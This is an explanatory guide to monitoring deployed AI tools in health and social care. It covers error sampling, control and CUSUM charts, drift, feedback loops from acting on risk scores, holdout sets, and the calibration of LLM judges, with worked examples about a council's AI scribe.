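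To find what a tool has missed, someone has to read a random sample of what it passed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists do this with X-rays that AI has classified as normal. If the council's reviewers read 100 of the 1,900 unflagged drafts and find 3 errors, they can estimate that all the unflagged drafts contain 57. Adding the 40 errors they already know about makes 97, so the overall error rate is about 5% and the automated check has found 41% of the errors. The estimate is rough because 3 errors in 100 is compatible with an error rate of 1% to 8% among the unflagged drafts. The overall rate could therefore be between 3% and 10%.

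The same method works for any risk-based sample, provided that every output has some chance of being selected and reviewers record that chance. A selected draft that had a one in 19 chance counts as 19 drafts in the calculation.

### Control charts

Monthly error rates go up and down even when the tool stays the same. A control chart plots each month's rate between two limits that chance alone would rarely take it past. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the normal rate:

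> p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the council's scribe normally makes errors in 10% of drafts and reviewers check 100 a month, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points and the limits are 1% and 19%. If the rate stayed at 10%, reviewers would find errors in 20 or more drafts, and so raise a false alarm, about once in 500 months.

If the true error rate rises to 15%, the monthly sample will contain the 20 or more errors needed to trigger an alarm in only 10.7% of months. The average wait for an alarm is more than nine months, and there is an even chance of no alarm in the first six. The rise means 100 extra faulty drafts a month across the service, so more than 900 would typically accumulate before the alarm. Checking 400 drafts a month would narrow the chart's limits to 5.5% and 14.5%, and the same rise would then trigger an alarm in more than half of months.

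Narrower limits without a larger sample cause false alarms. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), published by the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, reports that participants at a workshop suggested a 5% deviation from a benchmark, for example, might justify an investigation. If that means five percentage points, the council would investigate whenever it found 5 or fewer errors in 100 drafts, or 15 or more. Even if the scribe had not changed, this would happen in about one month in eight, so any limit has to take the sample size into account.

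### Cumulative sum charts

A control chart with monthly limits treats each month separately, so four slightly bad months in a row set off no alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess errors across months. The council's reviewers could start a running total at zero, then each month add the number of errors they find and subtract 12, which lies between the 10 errors they expect and the 15 they want to detect. They would reset the total to zero whenever it fell below zero and raise an alarm when it reached 8.

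| Month | Errors in 100 drafts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 0 |
| February | 12 | 0 |
| March | 10 | 0 |
| April | 14 | 2 |
| May | 17 | 7 |
| June | 15 | 10 (alarm) |

In this invented example, the true rate rose to 15% in April. No monthly rate came near the 19% limit, but the CUSUM chart signalled in the third month after the rise. The next table gives the averages.

| Chart | Average time to detect a rise from 10% to 15% | Average time between false alarms |
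|---|---|---|
| Monthly limits of 1% and 19% | 9.4 months | About 42 years |
| CUSUM, alarm at 8 | 3.3 months | About 9 years |
| CUSUM, alarm at 12 | 4.6 months | About 45 years |

With the alarm set at 12, the CUSUM chart detects the rise in half the time the monthly limits take, with no more false alarms. Lowering the alarm to 8 saves another five or six weeks but produces five times as many false alarms. One false alarm in nine years is manageable, but a council running 30 such charts, for different teams and types of error, would get one about every three and a half months.

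This chart detects only rises in the error rate. A second chart to detect falls is worthwhile, because a fall can mean that the reviewers have become less careful.

### Kinds of drift

An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of drift in the data.

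| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The people or records the tool receives | How those inputs relate to the outcome | A clinic starts to serve younger patients |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | What people with and without the outcome look like | Flu becomes more common in winter |
| Concept drift | How the inputs relate to the outcome | The mix of inputs | New guidelines change who gets a diagnosis |

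The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared scores from 2016 with those from 2020. They found that the share of high-risk flags that were right fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and estimated that the change in the false positive rate produced 18,288 more false positives.

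Nineteen of the model's inputs had shifted markedly, including telehealth use and hospital stays. But when Kolla and colleagues removed the suspect inputs and retrained the model, the drift was just as bad. The model was still nearly as good at picking out patients who died or went into hospital, but there were fewer of them. Their share of all patients had fallen from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the system went on flagging the top tenth. In 2016 the flags had included 48% of these patients. If they had still included 48% in 2020, 14.4% of flags would have been correct, almost exactly the actual figure.

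A model can also keep ranking people correctly while its probabilities become wrong, which statisticians call calibration drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which this happened to seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years. Calibration drift matters most when staff act on the probability itself, for example by visiting everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%.

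A supplier's update can suddenly change a tool's outputs. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules. When a hospital ran the old and new versions on the same scans, the number of nodules detected differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to alter follow-up decisions.

Running both versions on the same cases also makes it possible to detect a change with fewer cases. Suppose the council has 100 labelled recordings, and the old scribe makes an error in 10 drafts and the new one in 19. If these results came from two separate samples of 100, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. When both versions run on the same recordings, reviewers can see that both failed on 8, only the old one on 2 and only the new one on 11. If the versions were equally accurate, a split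 at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time.

The council should also run the old version twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, changed 25.5% of its answers when given the same radiology exam questions several months later. Without a repeat on the same day, nobody can tell how much of that change came from updates to the model.

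AI tools do not necessarily get worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* discusses a widely quoted finding that 91% of models degrade over time. This figure comes from 128 combinations of models and datasets in several fields, and is not an estimate of how many medical tools will degrade.

### What to watch before the ground truth arrives

The outcome that a risk score predicts may take months to arrive, and reviewing a scribe's drafts takes weeks. Meanwhile, an organisation can track how many cases the tool processes, how often it fails, how long it takes, what its inputs look like, and how often it produces each kind of output. For a scribe, this could include the average length of a draft and the share of drafts with an empty section.

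These signals can reveal a serious fault quickly. After a routine software upgrade to a breast-screening system, an AI tool began recommending recall for nearly half of the women screened, three times as many as before, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. The clinical team could detect the fault without waiting to learn who had cancer. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and a new threshold brought the recall rate back to normal.

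A shift in inputs need not mean more errors. If the council starts recording more meetings in schools and the scribe is equally accurate there, the error rate stays the same. A shift towards easier cases can even lower it. Errors can also increase when the inputs haven't changed, as in pure concept drift, and a monitor that checks only inputs will miss this.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated this kind of monitoring with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They compared the pattern of predictions for newer patients with that for earlier ones, without waiting for outcomes. The method found no shift after two of the hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It did find shifts after another hospital changed how often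 it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease there fell by 0.12, a large drop on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Detecting a shift also depended on the length of the period compared. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the Covid-19 pandemic as a single block, but when they used two-week windows they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

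A real rise in the error rate can come from a change in the inputs, even if the tool performs as it did before. If the share of interpreted meetings doubles from 10% to 20%, and the scribe still makes errors in 14% of those meetings and 4% of the rest, the council's overall error rate rises from 5% to 6%. The scribe is no worse, but more families have errors in their files. Reviewers therefore need to compare error rates within each group over time before they blame the supplier.

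### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

Dolin and colleagues want organisations to replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Under their proposal, an organisation would turn each monitoring question into a test and choose its error rates in advance.

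The monitoring team first tests whether the data have changed since deployment. The null hypothesis, which the team keeps unless the evidence against it is strong, is that the old and new data come from the same distribution. If the team rejects it, a further test covers performance:

> Null hypothesis: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ
>
> Alternative: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The team compares the tool's current performance with its performance before deployment and checks whether any drop is larger than the organisation will tolerate. It can also test current performance against a fixed minimum standard. If performance has dropped too far, the team looks for the groups of patients most affected.

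The main advantage is that the organisation must say beforehand how much deterioration is too much. But a tool can pass because the sample is small. Suppose the council checks 100 drafts a month, knows its usual error rate is 10% and will tolerate 12%. To keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5%, it should act only when it finds 18 or more errors. If the true rate has risen to 15%, it will find that many in only 24% of months. Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms when many tests run at once.

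They also name several problems that remain open:

- Tests lose power when each record has many variables, and it is hard to know which test to choose.
- Label shift and concept drift can occur together, and standard tests do not separate them.
- Ground truth is scarce. Substitutes such as billing codes add noise and may themselves drift.
- There is no settled way to find the groups for whom a tool has got worse.
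- Gradual decline is hard to detect with limited data, especially in small groups.

The framework covers predictive models, such as risk scores, and explicitly excludes generative ones, so it does not yet apply to AI scribes. It also assumes that the cases within each period are independent. Drafts from the same social worker are not independent, and a council that ignored this would get more false alarms than planned.

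### A change found at the Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, where 17 imaging algorithms developed by its own staff run more than 10,000 times a week in total. Staff noticed from control charts and a weekly email that the weekly number of runs had fallen to zero for two of the algorithms. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. Staff could not have detected this from an error rate calculated from the algorithm's outputs, because there were no outputs.

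Another algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck, and specialists correct the outlines before turning them into 3D images. It failed more and more often during 2024, although its running average failure rate stayed below 5%. Each failure looked different to the staff who reported it. The team found only after pooling a year's cases that many came from the very large images and thin slices produced by new CT scanners.

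The failures slowed the specialists, whose median turnaround time was 19 minutes when they had an AI outline to start from and 44 minutes when they didn't. The algorithm often ran for more than an hour on a large image before it failed, longer than the specialists needed to do the job themselves. The team stopped sending it large images and began work on a new model.

These were mostly failures to produce any output, which are much easier to count than wrong outputs. Cook and colleagues rely on staff to notice and report wrong outputs.

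### FAMOS at Leeds and Glasgow

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) is a dashboard for monitoring AI tools from several suppliers at once. Newton's Tree, a London company, built it and tested it at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. Each hospital processes its own data and shares only summaries. The project was part of the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, and the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes its aim as spotting trends early enough to act before a safety incident. FAMOS tracks the quality of the inputs, the AI's outputs, and how often staff agree with the AI. Very high or rising agreement may indicate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought.

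In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) report a simulation in which two commercial AI tools processed stored chest X-rays, 898 at Leeds and 564 at Glasgow. The team wanted at least 383 X-rays from each patient group, such as men, women, under-60s and inpatients. That is enough to measure a rate in one group to within five percentage points, but it gives only about a 55% chance of detecting a difference between a rate of 10% in one group and 15% in another. If the target applied to each hospital separately, Glasgow missed it, because men and women alone would have required 766 X-rays.

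*Inputs.* FAMOS flagged 78 of the Leeds X-rays as unusual, and 90% of those had a quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. The number flagged is less informative because the team derived the threshold from the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, so FAMOS would have flagged a little under a tenth of them whatever their quality.

The Leeds team ran a CUSUM chart for each finding the tools could report, adjusting for patients' age and sex. It used simulation to set the alarm limits so that each chart would have about a 5% chance of a false signal if the tool was stable. Most findings were stable, but four gave drift signals. The team did not correct for running many charts at once, and forty such charts would produce two false signals on average. Neither supplier updated its tool during the study, so the signals may be due to chance or a change in the mix of patients.

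The equivalent Glasgow data no longer existed because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the team tried to extract them after that. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic extraction.

Four readers at each hospital judged 180 X-rays each, over ten sessions in three months. At Leeds, agreement with the AI started at about 72% and did not rise. At Glasgow, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last, according to the study's statistical model (p = 0.02). However, no individual reader crossed the limits on the CUSUM charts. One Glasgow reader agreed with the AI more over time and another agreed less.

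Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, wrote in the company's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* that one site "showed higher automation bias". The 2026 paper, which Shuaib co-wrote, makes a more cautious claim. Nobody established which X-rays the AI had read correctly, so the Glasgow readers may have become complacent or may have learned when to trust it. The readers also differed in ways unrelated to FAMOS. Those at Glasgow were trainees who sometimes worked at night, while most of those at Leeds were experienced radiographers working office hours.

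The study shows that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring and see results on the dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrives. The team did not measure accuracy or introduce a known fault to test the dashboard, so the study does not show how reliably FAMOS would detect a tool that had become less accurate. Participants in the MHRA workshop also worried that FAMOS could miss changes affecting particular groups of patients, because it did not include demographic data.

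The Airlock report describes how to set alarm thresholds as an unresolved problem. Workshop participants suggested that each hospital set two thresholds, a lower one that triggers closer monitoring and a higher one that triggers intervention. As in the CUSUM example, a hospital can calculate how long it would take to detect a given decline at each threshold and how many false alarms to expect.

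## Measuring a prediction's accuracy when staff act on it

Reviewers can check an AI scribe's draft against a recording, which stays the same whatever staff do with the draft. A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, and staff use the score to change what happens. The recorded outcome therefore reflects both the prediction and the staff's response to it.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome

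Suppose a hospital uses a tool to score 1,000 patients for their risk of deteriorating, and the tool flags 100. Without treatment, 40 of those would deteriorate. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. Another 20 patients deteriorate among the 900 the tool did not flag.

| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
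| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 60, or 67% | 10 of 30, or 33% |

The tool found two-thirds of the patients who would have deteriorated if staff had not acted, and 30 people are better off. Yet according to the records, it is wrong nine times in ten and misses two-thirds of the patients who deteriorate.

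*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in a model that warns of septic shock. If staff give fluids and hydrocortisone in time, the patient's blood pressure never drops and the warning looks like a false alarm. Models that prompt the most effective treatments can therefore appear the least accurate, and staff may stop trusting a tool that works.

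The records can also hide a real decline. If 10 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate, there could have been 40 true cases and a treatment that saved three-quarters of them, or 20 true cases and a treatment that saved half. If the tool and the treatment both worsened from the first case to the second, a control chart of correct flags would stay flat.

A model retrained on these records would predict that only 10% of patients like the 100 will deteriorate. If staff treat only people with a predicted risk above 20%, they would stop treating these patients, and 30 more would deteriorate than under the old model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of QRISK3, a cardiovascular risk score. Doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to people with high scores, so a model refitted to the results would underestimate the danger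 of high blood pressure.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) estimates how much accuracy models lose when staff act on predictions, using a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a mortality model's specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one round of retraining. The loss was 8% to 15% for a mortality model built after the hospital had started using a different model, for kidney injury. A hospital that uses several models therefore has to consider how staff respond to all of them.

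### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes an organisation learns a person's outcome only if it made a particular decision about them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. The researchers can see whether a child went into care within two years only if a call worker sent the case for investigation. For the other cases, they have no outcome to compare with a prediction.

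Older American figures in *Sibyl* (2021) illustrate how much outcome data can be missing. Agencies investigated 56% of referrals and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those, or about 9 in every 100 referrals. The other 44 were not investigated, so they had no finding either way. Even if every investigation was correct, the true number of referrals involving abuse or neglect could be anywhere from 9 to 53 in every 100.

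Suppose a council investigates only the families that a score flags. The score flags 100 of 1,000 referrals, and investigators find that a child is being harmed in 40 of them. A child is also being harmed in 60 of the other 900 families, but nobody visits them. The records contain 40 cases of harm, all flagged, so the score's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 40%.

### Outcomes that stand in for harm

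Allegheny's screening tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. Removal is a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for the harm the agency wants to prevent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in 2024 that the first version also predicted further calls to the hotline, and that it dropped this target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

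Removal is a closer measure of serious harm than a phone call, but it still depends on what investigators notice and what a court accepts. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 families and 50 seriously harmed children, but courts remove 30 children in one district and 15 in the other. A model that predicted removal perfectly would rate the first district twice as dangerous, and checking its accuracy against removals would show no error.

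The county withholds the score from investigators and caseworkers, so the score cannot sway their view of whether a child should be removed. But it does influence whom they investigate, because a score of 18 to 20 out of 20 for a household with a child under 16 sets the default decision to "investigate". Supervisors regularly override this default.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A poor prognosis can lead staff to withhold treatment, and the patient then does badly, as predicted. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this leaves a model's measured accuracy intact.

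In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

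In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone has radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive. Even though 20 more people die, the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

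The mathematical proof covers a deliberately simple case in which one yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and it now treats only one group. Since treatment has changed for only one group, a change in the AUC shows whether that group's outcomes have moved towards or away from the other group's. Whether the change is good depends on both the old policy and the new one.

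| Whom staff treat now | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row and the hospital that treats flagged patients in the bottom row. The model's AUC there falls from 0.80 to 0.62 because the treatment works.

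Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, meaning its probabilities match the outcomes, then the model has not improved treatment decisions. Suppose the model gives a group a 40% risk, and 40% of the group still deteriorate once staff are acting on the score. Either staff treat the group as they did before, or the treatment has no effect on that outcome. A team that monitored only calibration would consider this result satisfactory.

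The table rarely applies exactly, because few hospitals treated everyone or no one before they had a model, and most models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for judging a model that a hospital has already launched without proper evaluation. The table is still a good reason not to treat a high AUC as proof of safety.

Retraining can lock in such a prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients go without it and die, and the model, retrained on these deaths, puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would have no data to show it.

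Even when a poor prognosis was correct, it may be impossible to confirm from the records. When doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, the patient's death does not show whether recovery was possible. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, limits on treatment or another terminal event made it impossible to know whether they could have recovered. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery if treatment had continued. Models with similar AUCs for the remaining patients gave substantially different probabilities for these 1,429. The experts may be wrong, but without their estimates nobody would have noticed that the models disagreed about more than half the patients.

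### Running the tool silently before launch

In a silent trial, the tool scores real patients in the setting where the hospital plans to use it, but staff do not see the results. Since the score cannot affect treatment, about 40 of the 100 flagged patients in the first example would deteriorate, or fewer in practice because staff notice and treat some patients without a prompt. The trial therefore measures risk under ordinary care, not risk without treatment.

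Hiding a tool's predictions from staff during a trial does not fix a poor proxy or reveal outcomes that nobody records. *The silent trial* describes a test of a tool for detecting obstructed kidneys, which used surgery as the sign of an obstruction. Whether a patient has surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. The method also stops working once staff start using the tool's predictions. A hospital can run an updated version silently beside the old one, but staff are still acting on the old scores.

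Silent trials pose an ethical problem because the research team may hold a correct warning about a patient whose doctors cannot see it. The hospital should decide in advance who, if anyone, looks at the scores during the trial and when they must alert the doctors, although each intervention alters an outcome the team wanted to observe. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by its researchers found that the way teams run silent trials varies hugely and that clear guidelines are lacking.

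### Withholding the score at random

After launch, a hospital can leave a small random share of patients without a score, as *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes. Staff care for these patients, called the holdout set, as they did before the tool existed. Once the outcomes are known, the team can calculate the scores these patients would have received and compare them with the outcomes.

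If the hospital scored 1,000 patients a month and withheld the scores of 5% of them, staff would not see flags for about five patients a month. Measuring the share of correct flags to within ten percentage points would require about 92 such patients, which would take a year and a half. If staff would not have treated any of them without a flag, about 28 would deteriorate when treatment could have prevented it, which would be hard to defend with a treatment that effective.

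Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues weigh the harm to people in the holdout set, who go without a score, against the harm an outdated or biased score does to everyone else. A larger holdout set makes the updated model more accurate but leaves more people without a score. Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated the best holdout size at 10,271, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. Both estimates rely partly on synthetic data.

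They argue that not having a holdout set can be unethical, because the alternatives leave the whole population with a worse score. But they accept that in some settings denying even one person a score is unacceptable. The case for withholding scores is strongest when the condition is mild or ordinary care already catches most cases.

The method assumes that staff treat people in the holdout set as if the tool did not exist. After a year of using it, clinicians may have learned whom it tends to flag and may apply that knowledge to everyone. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the score reduces this problem. Patients who had a score but no treatment cannot replace a holdout set, because staff usually had a reason not to treat them.

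### Auditing cases that the score did not flag

Withholding scores does not help if nobody investigates the families concerned. The council in the earlier example could instead investigate a random 90 of its 900 unflagged referrals. If it found harm in 6, it would estimate 60 cases among the 900 and a sensitivity of 40% for the score. With only 6 cases found, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity would run from about 24% to 61%.

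The other 84 families would go through an investigation so that the council could measure its tool's accuracy. *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking cases by how much uncertainty each new outcome would remove relative to its cost, which might reduce the number of visits. In a less intrusive audit, an experienced social worker would reread the referral and judge whether it deserved an investigation. This would provide only an opinion, and the social worker could not spot a danger that the caller never mentioned.

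### Using outcomes that staff do not control

Doctors record hospital admissions for injury, not the agency that uses the score, and the records cover families whether or not anyone investigated them. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, researchers used injury admissions as a measure in a randomised trial of a screening tool in Larimer County, Colorado.

Such admissions are rare, and most neglect never leads to one, so a council would need data on many families or over many years to learn much. An investigation may prevent an injury, which again makes a correct flag look wrong. The council would also have to link health records for families it has no reason to suspect, which needs a legal basis and a strong justification.

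### Adjusting for what staff did

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, try to measure a model's accuracy while staff are using it. Their example is a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. It estimates each patient's risk with and without an early follow-up appointment, and a clinician decides whether to give the patient one.

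Several of their designs use weighting, which also works for the deterioration score. Suppose each of 100 flagged patients has a one in five chance of going untreated. Staff treat 80, and 8 of the other 20 deteriorate. Each untreated patient counts as five, which gives the correct estimate that 40 of the 100 would have deteriorated without treatment. But if staff had chosen the 20 who looked healthiest to go untreated, perhaps only 2 would have deteriorated, and the same calculation would give 10, which is too low.

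To avoid that error, the data must include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) assume this is true of child welfare hotlines, where they think the data capture most of what call screeners use. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that the assumption may fail when decisions draw on unrecorded "soft information", such as interviews, and social workers constantly rely on such information.

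Weighting also requires that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If staff treat all 100 flagged patients, there are no untreated flagged patients to weight. Feng and colleagues point out that this is more likely to happen with an accurate model.

They compare six designs, which combine three alarm rules with two sources of data.

| What triggers an alarm | If the hospital randomises treatment | If clinicians decide as usual |
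|---|---|---|
| The average share of correct predictions is too low | Every patient must have some chance of each option | The same, and the data must include all the reasons for treatment |
| The share is too low in any chosen group | As above | As above |
| The predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Neither assumption | The data must include all the reasons for treatment |

With ordinary decisions, the first two rules also need an initial period, before monitoring starts, in which the team learns how clinicians choose treatments. The third rule avoids weighting because it compares each outcome with the risk the model gave for the treatment the patient received. In this form, it does not work for a tool that gives only one risk per patient. The third rule's alarms are also harder to interpret, since they may mean that the model was never well calibrated for a small group.

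Feng and colleagues simulated twelve versions of a sudden change in patients' risk. An unadjusted chart of recorded accuracy raised an alarm fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the model's recorded accuracy had already dropped at launch. In other versions it was among the slowest. Among the designs that adjusted for treatment, those using the third rule were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomising treatment helped only in some versions, and Feng and colleagues concluded that the third rule with ordinary treatment decisions was a reasonable choice for this model. This avoids the ethical problem of overriding clinicians' judgement by randomising treatment, since withholding a score leaves them free to treat. But these are simulations, and the chosen design still depends on complete records.

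Those records should include whether staff used the score in making the decision. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the use of a score from the treatment the clinician then intended and the treatment the patient received. A flagged patient who gets treatment might have got it without the score, and one who doesn't may have refused it. A log showing that the score appeared on screen does not prove that anyone considered it. A hospital could ask clinicians to confirm that they have read the score before they finalise a decision, and to note the treatment they intend.

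## Using AI models to check AI outputs

The council can afford to have people check about 100 of its 2,000 monthly drafts, but an AI judge could read them all. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested AI judges on AI summaries of patients' earlier visits. Physicians took about ten minutes to score a summary, while the best judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. At that price, the council could have every draft scored for about $100 a month. Suppliers have far more drafts to check. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, mention one whose system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week.

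Having an AI judge read every draft removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but it doesn't correct the judge's own mistakes. A judge that misses half of the errors in 100 drafts will still miss about half of the errors in 2,000.

### Setting up a judge

A Mayo Clinic chatbot answers patients' questions about their operations. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) describe how they built an LLM judge to check the chatbot's answers.

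The judge received each patient's question, the chatbot's answer, the type of operation and the clinic's approved guidance. A judge for an AI scribe would usually receive the draft and a transcript of the meeting, so it can't detect errors in the transcript. When the software has transcribed "fighting" as "fishfingers", a draft about fishfingers matches the transcript. Someone still has to check transcripts against recordings.

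The rubric is the list of criteria that the judge applies. The Mayo judge first checked whether a question was within the chatbot's remit, then whether the answer was correct, complete and safe. A judge can easily miss anything the rubric leaves out. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a scribe that omits a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions, the note can still pass.

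An AI judge's verdict may be a yes or no, a score or a category, usually with a reason. If it is a score, the organisation has to choose the cut-off below which the judge flags an output. The reasons need checking too. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on whether chatbots' answers to medical questions were complete. When a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their accounts of what was missing fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

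Calibrating a judge means comparing its verdicts with human labels and adjusting the judge until the two match well enough. At the Mayo Clinic, physicians wrote 132 practice questions and revised the judge's instructions wherever its verdicts differed from their own. They then stopped changing the instructions and tested the judge on 1,285 real exchanges that physicians had already classified.

| Physicians' view of the answer | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
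|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 322 | 35 | 357 |
| Correct | 50 | 878 | 928 |

The judge had a sensitivity of 90% for incorrect answers and a specificity of 95%. These are good results, but the confidence intervals are too narrow because Collaco and colleagues treated the exchanges as independent, although they came from only 112 patients.

The judge and the physicians agreed on 93% of exchanges, but a judge can have a high agreement rate and still miss every unsafe output. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that passes every note agrees with the clinicians on 95 of them, and so does a judge that catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones.

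A calibration holds only for the version of the judge that the team tested. The results can change greatly if the team changes the instruction, as happened in the census of three scribes, or if the supplier updates the underlying model. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, instructions and settings before testing, and treating the judge as new after any later change. The team can then run the new judge on the same labelled cases. Clinicians also need to label some new cases, because results on old cases don't measure how well the judge handles the people the service sees now.

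### Omission blindness

The Mayo judge could compare each answer with approved guidance, but a judge looking for omissions in a scribe's draft has to notice that the draft leaves out something from a long conversation. Fox, Markham and colleagues, who also produced the census, tested this ability in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026). They gave judges notes from which they had removed a known fact.

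The researchers could not use clinicians' notes as the correct versions, because all 98 that they audited, from two public collections of simulated consultations, differed materially from their transcripts. So they listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made copies with one error each. Of the 500 resulting pairs, 298 had a copy that omitted a fact, and 202 had a copy with a false statement added or a true one altered. After excluding five pairs connected with earlier development work, they tested the judges on 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and 112 clean notes.

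They built eight judges that differed in three ways. Half checked only that the transcript supported everything in the note, and half also looked for anything important that was missing. Half answered yes or no, and half gave a score from 0 to 10. Half ran once, and half ran eight times and combined the results.

Fox and colleagues first compared each judge's results for the two notes in a pair. A judge that guessed would rate the flawed note lower half the time, counting ties as half. Individual judges rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

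In ordinary use there is no clean copy to compare with, so a judge has to decide whether to flag a note from that note alone. The table shows four of the eight judges.

| What the judge checked | How it answered | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes or no, once | 9.6% | 8.9% |
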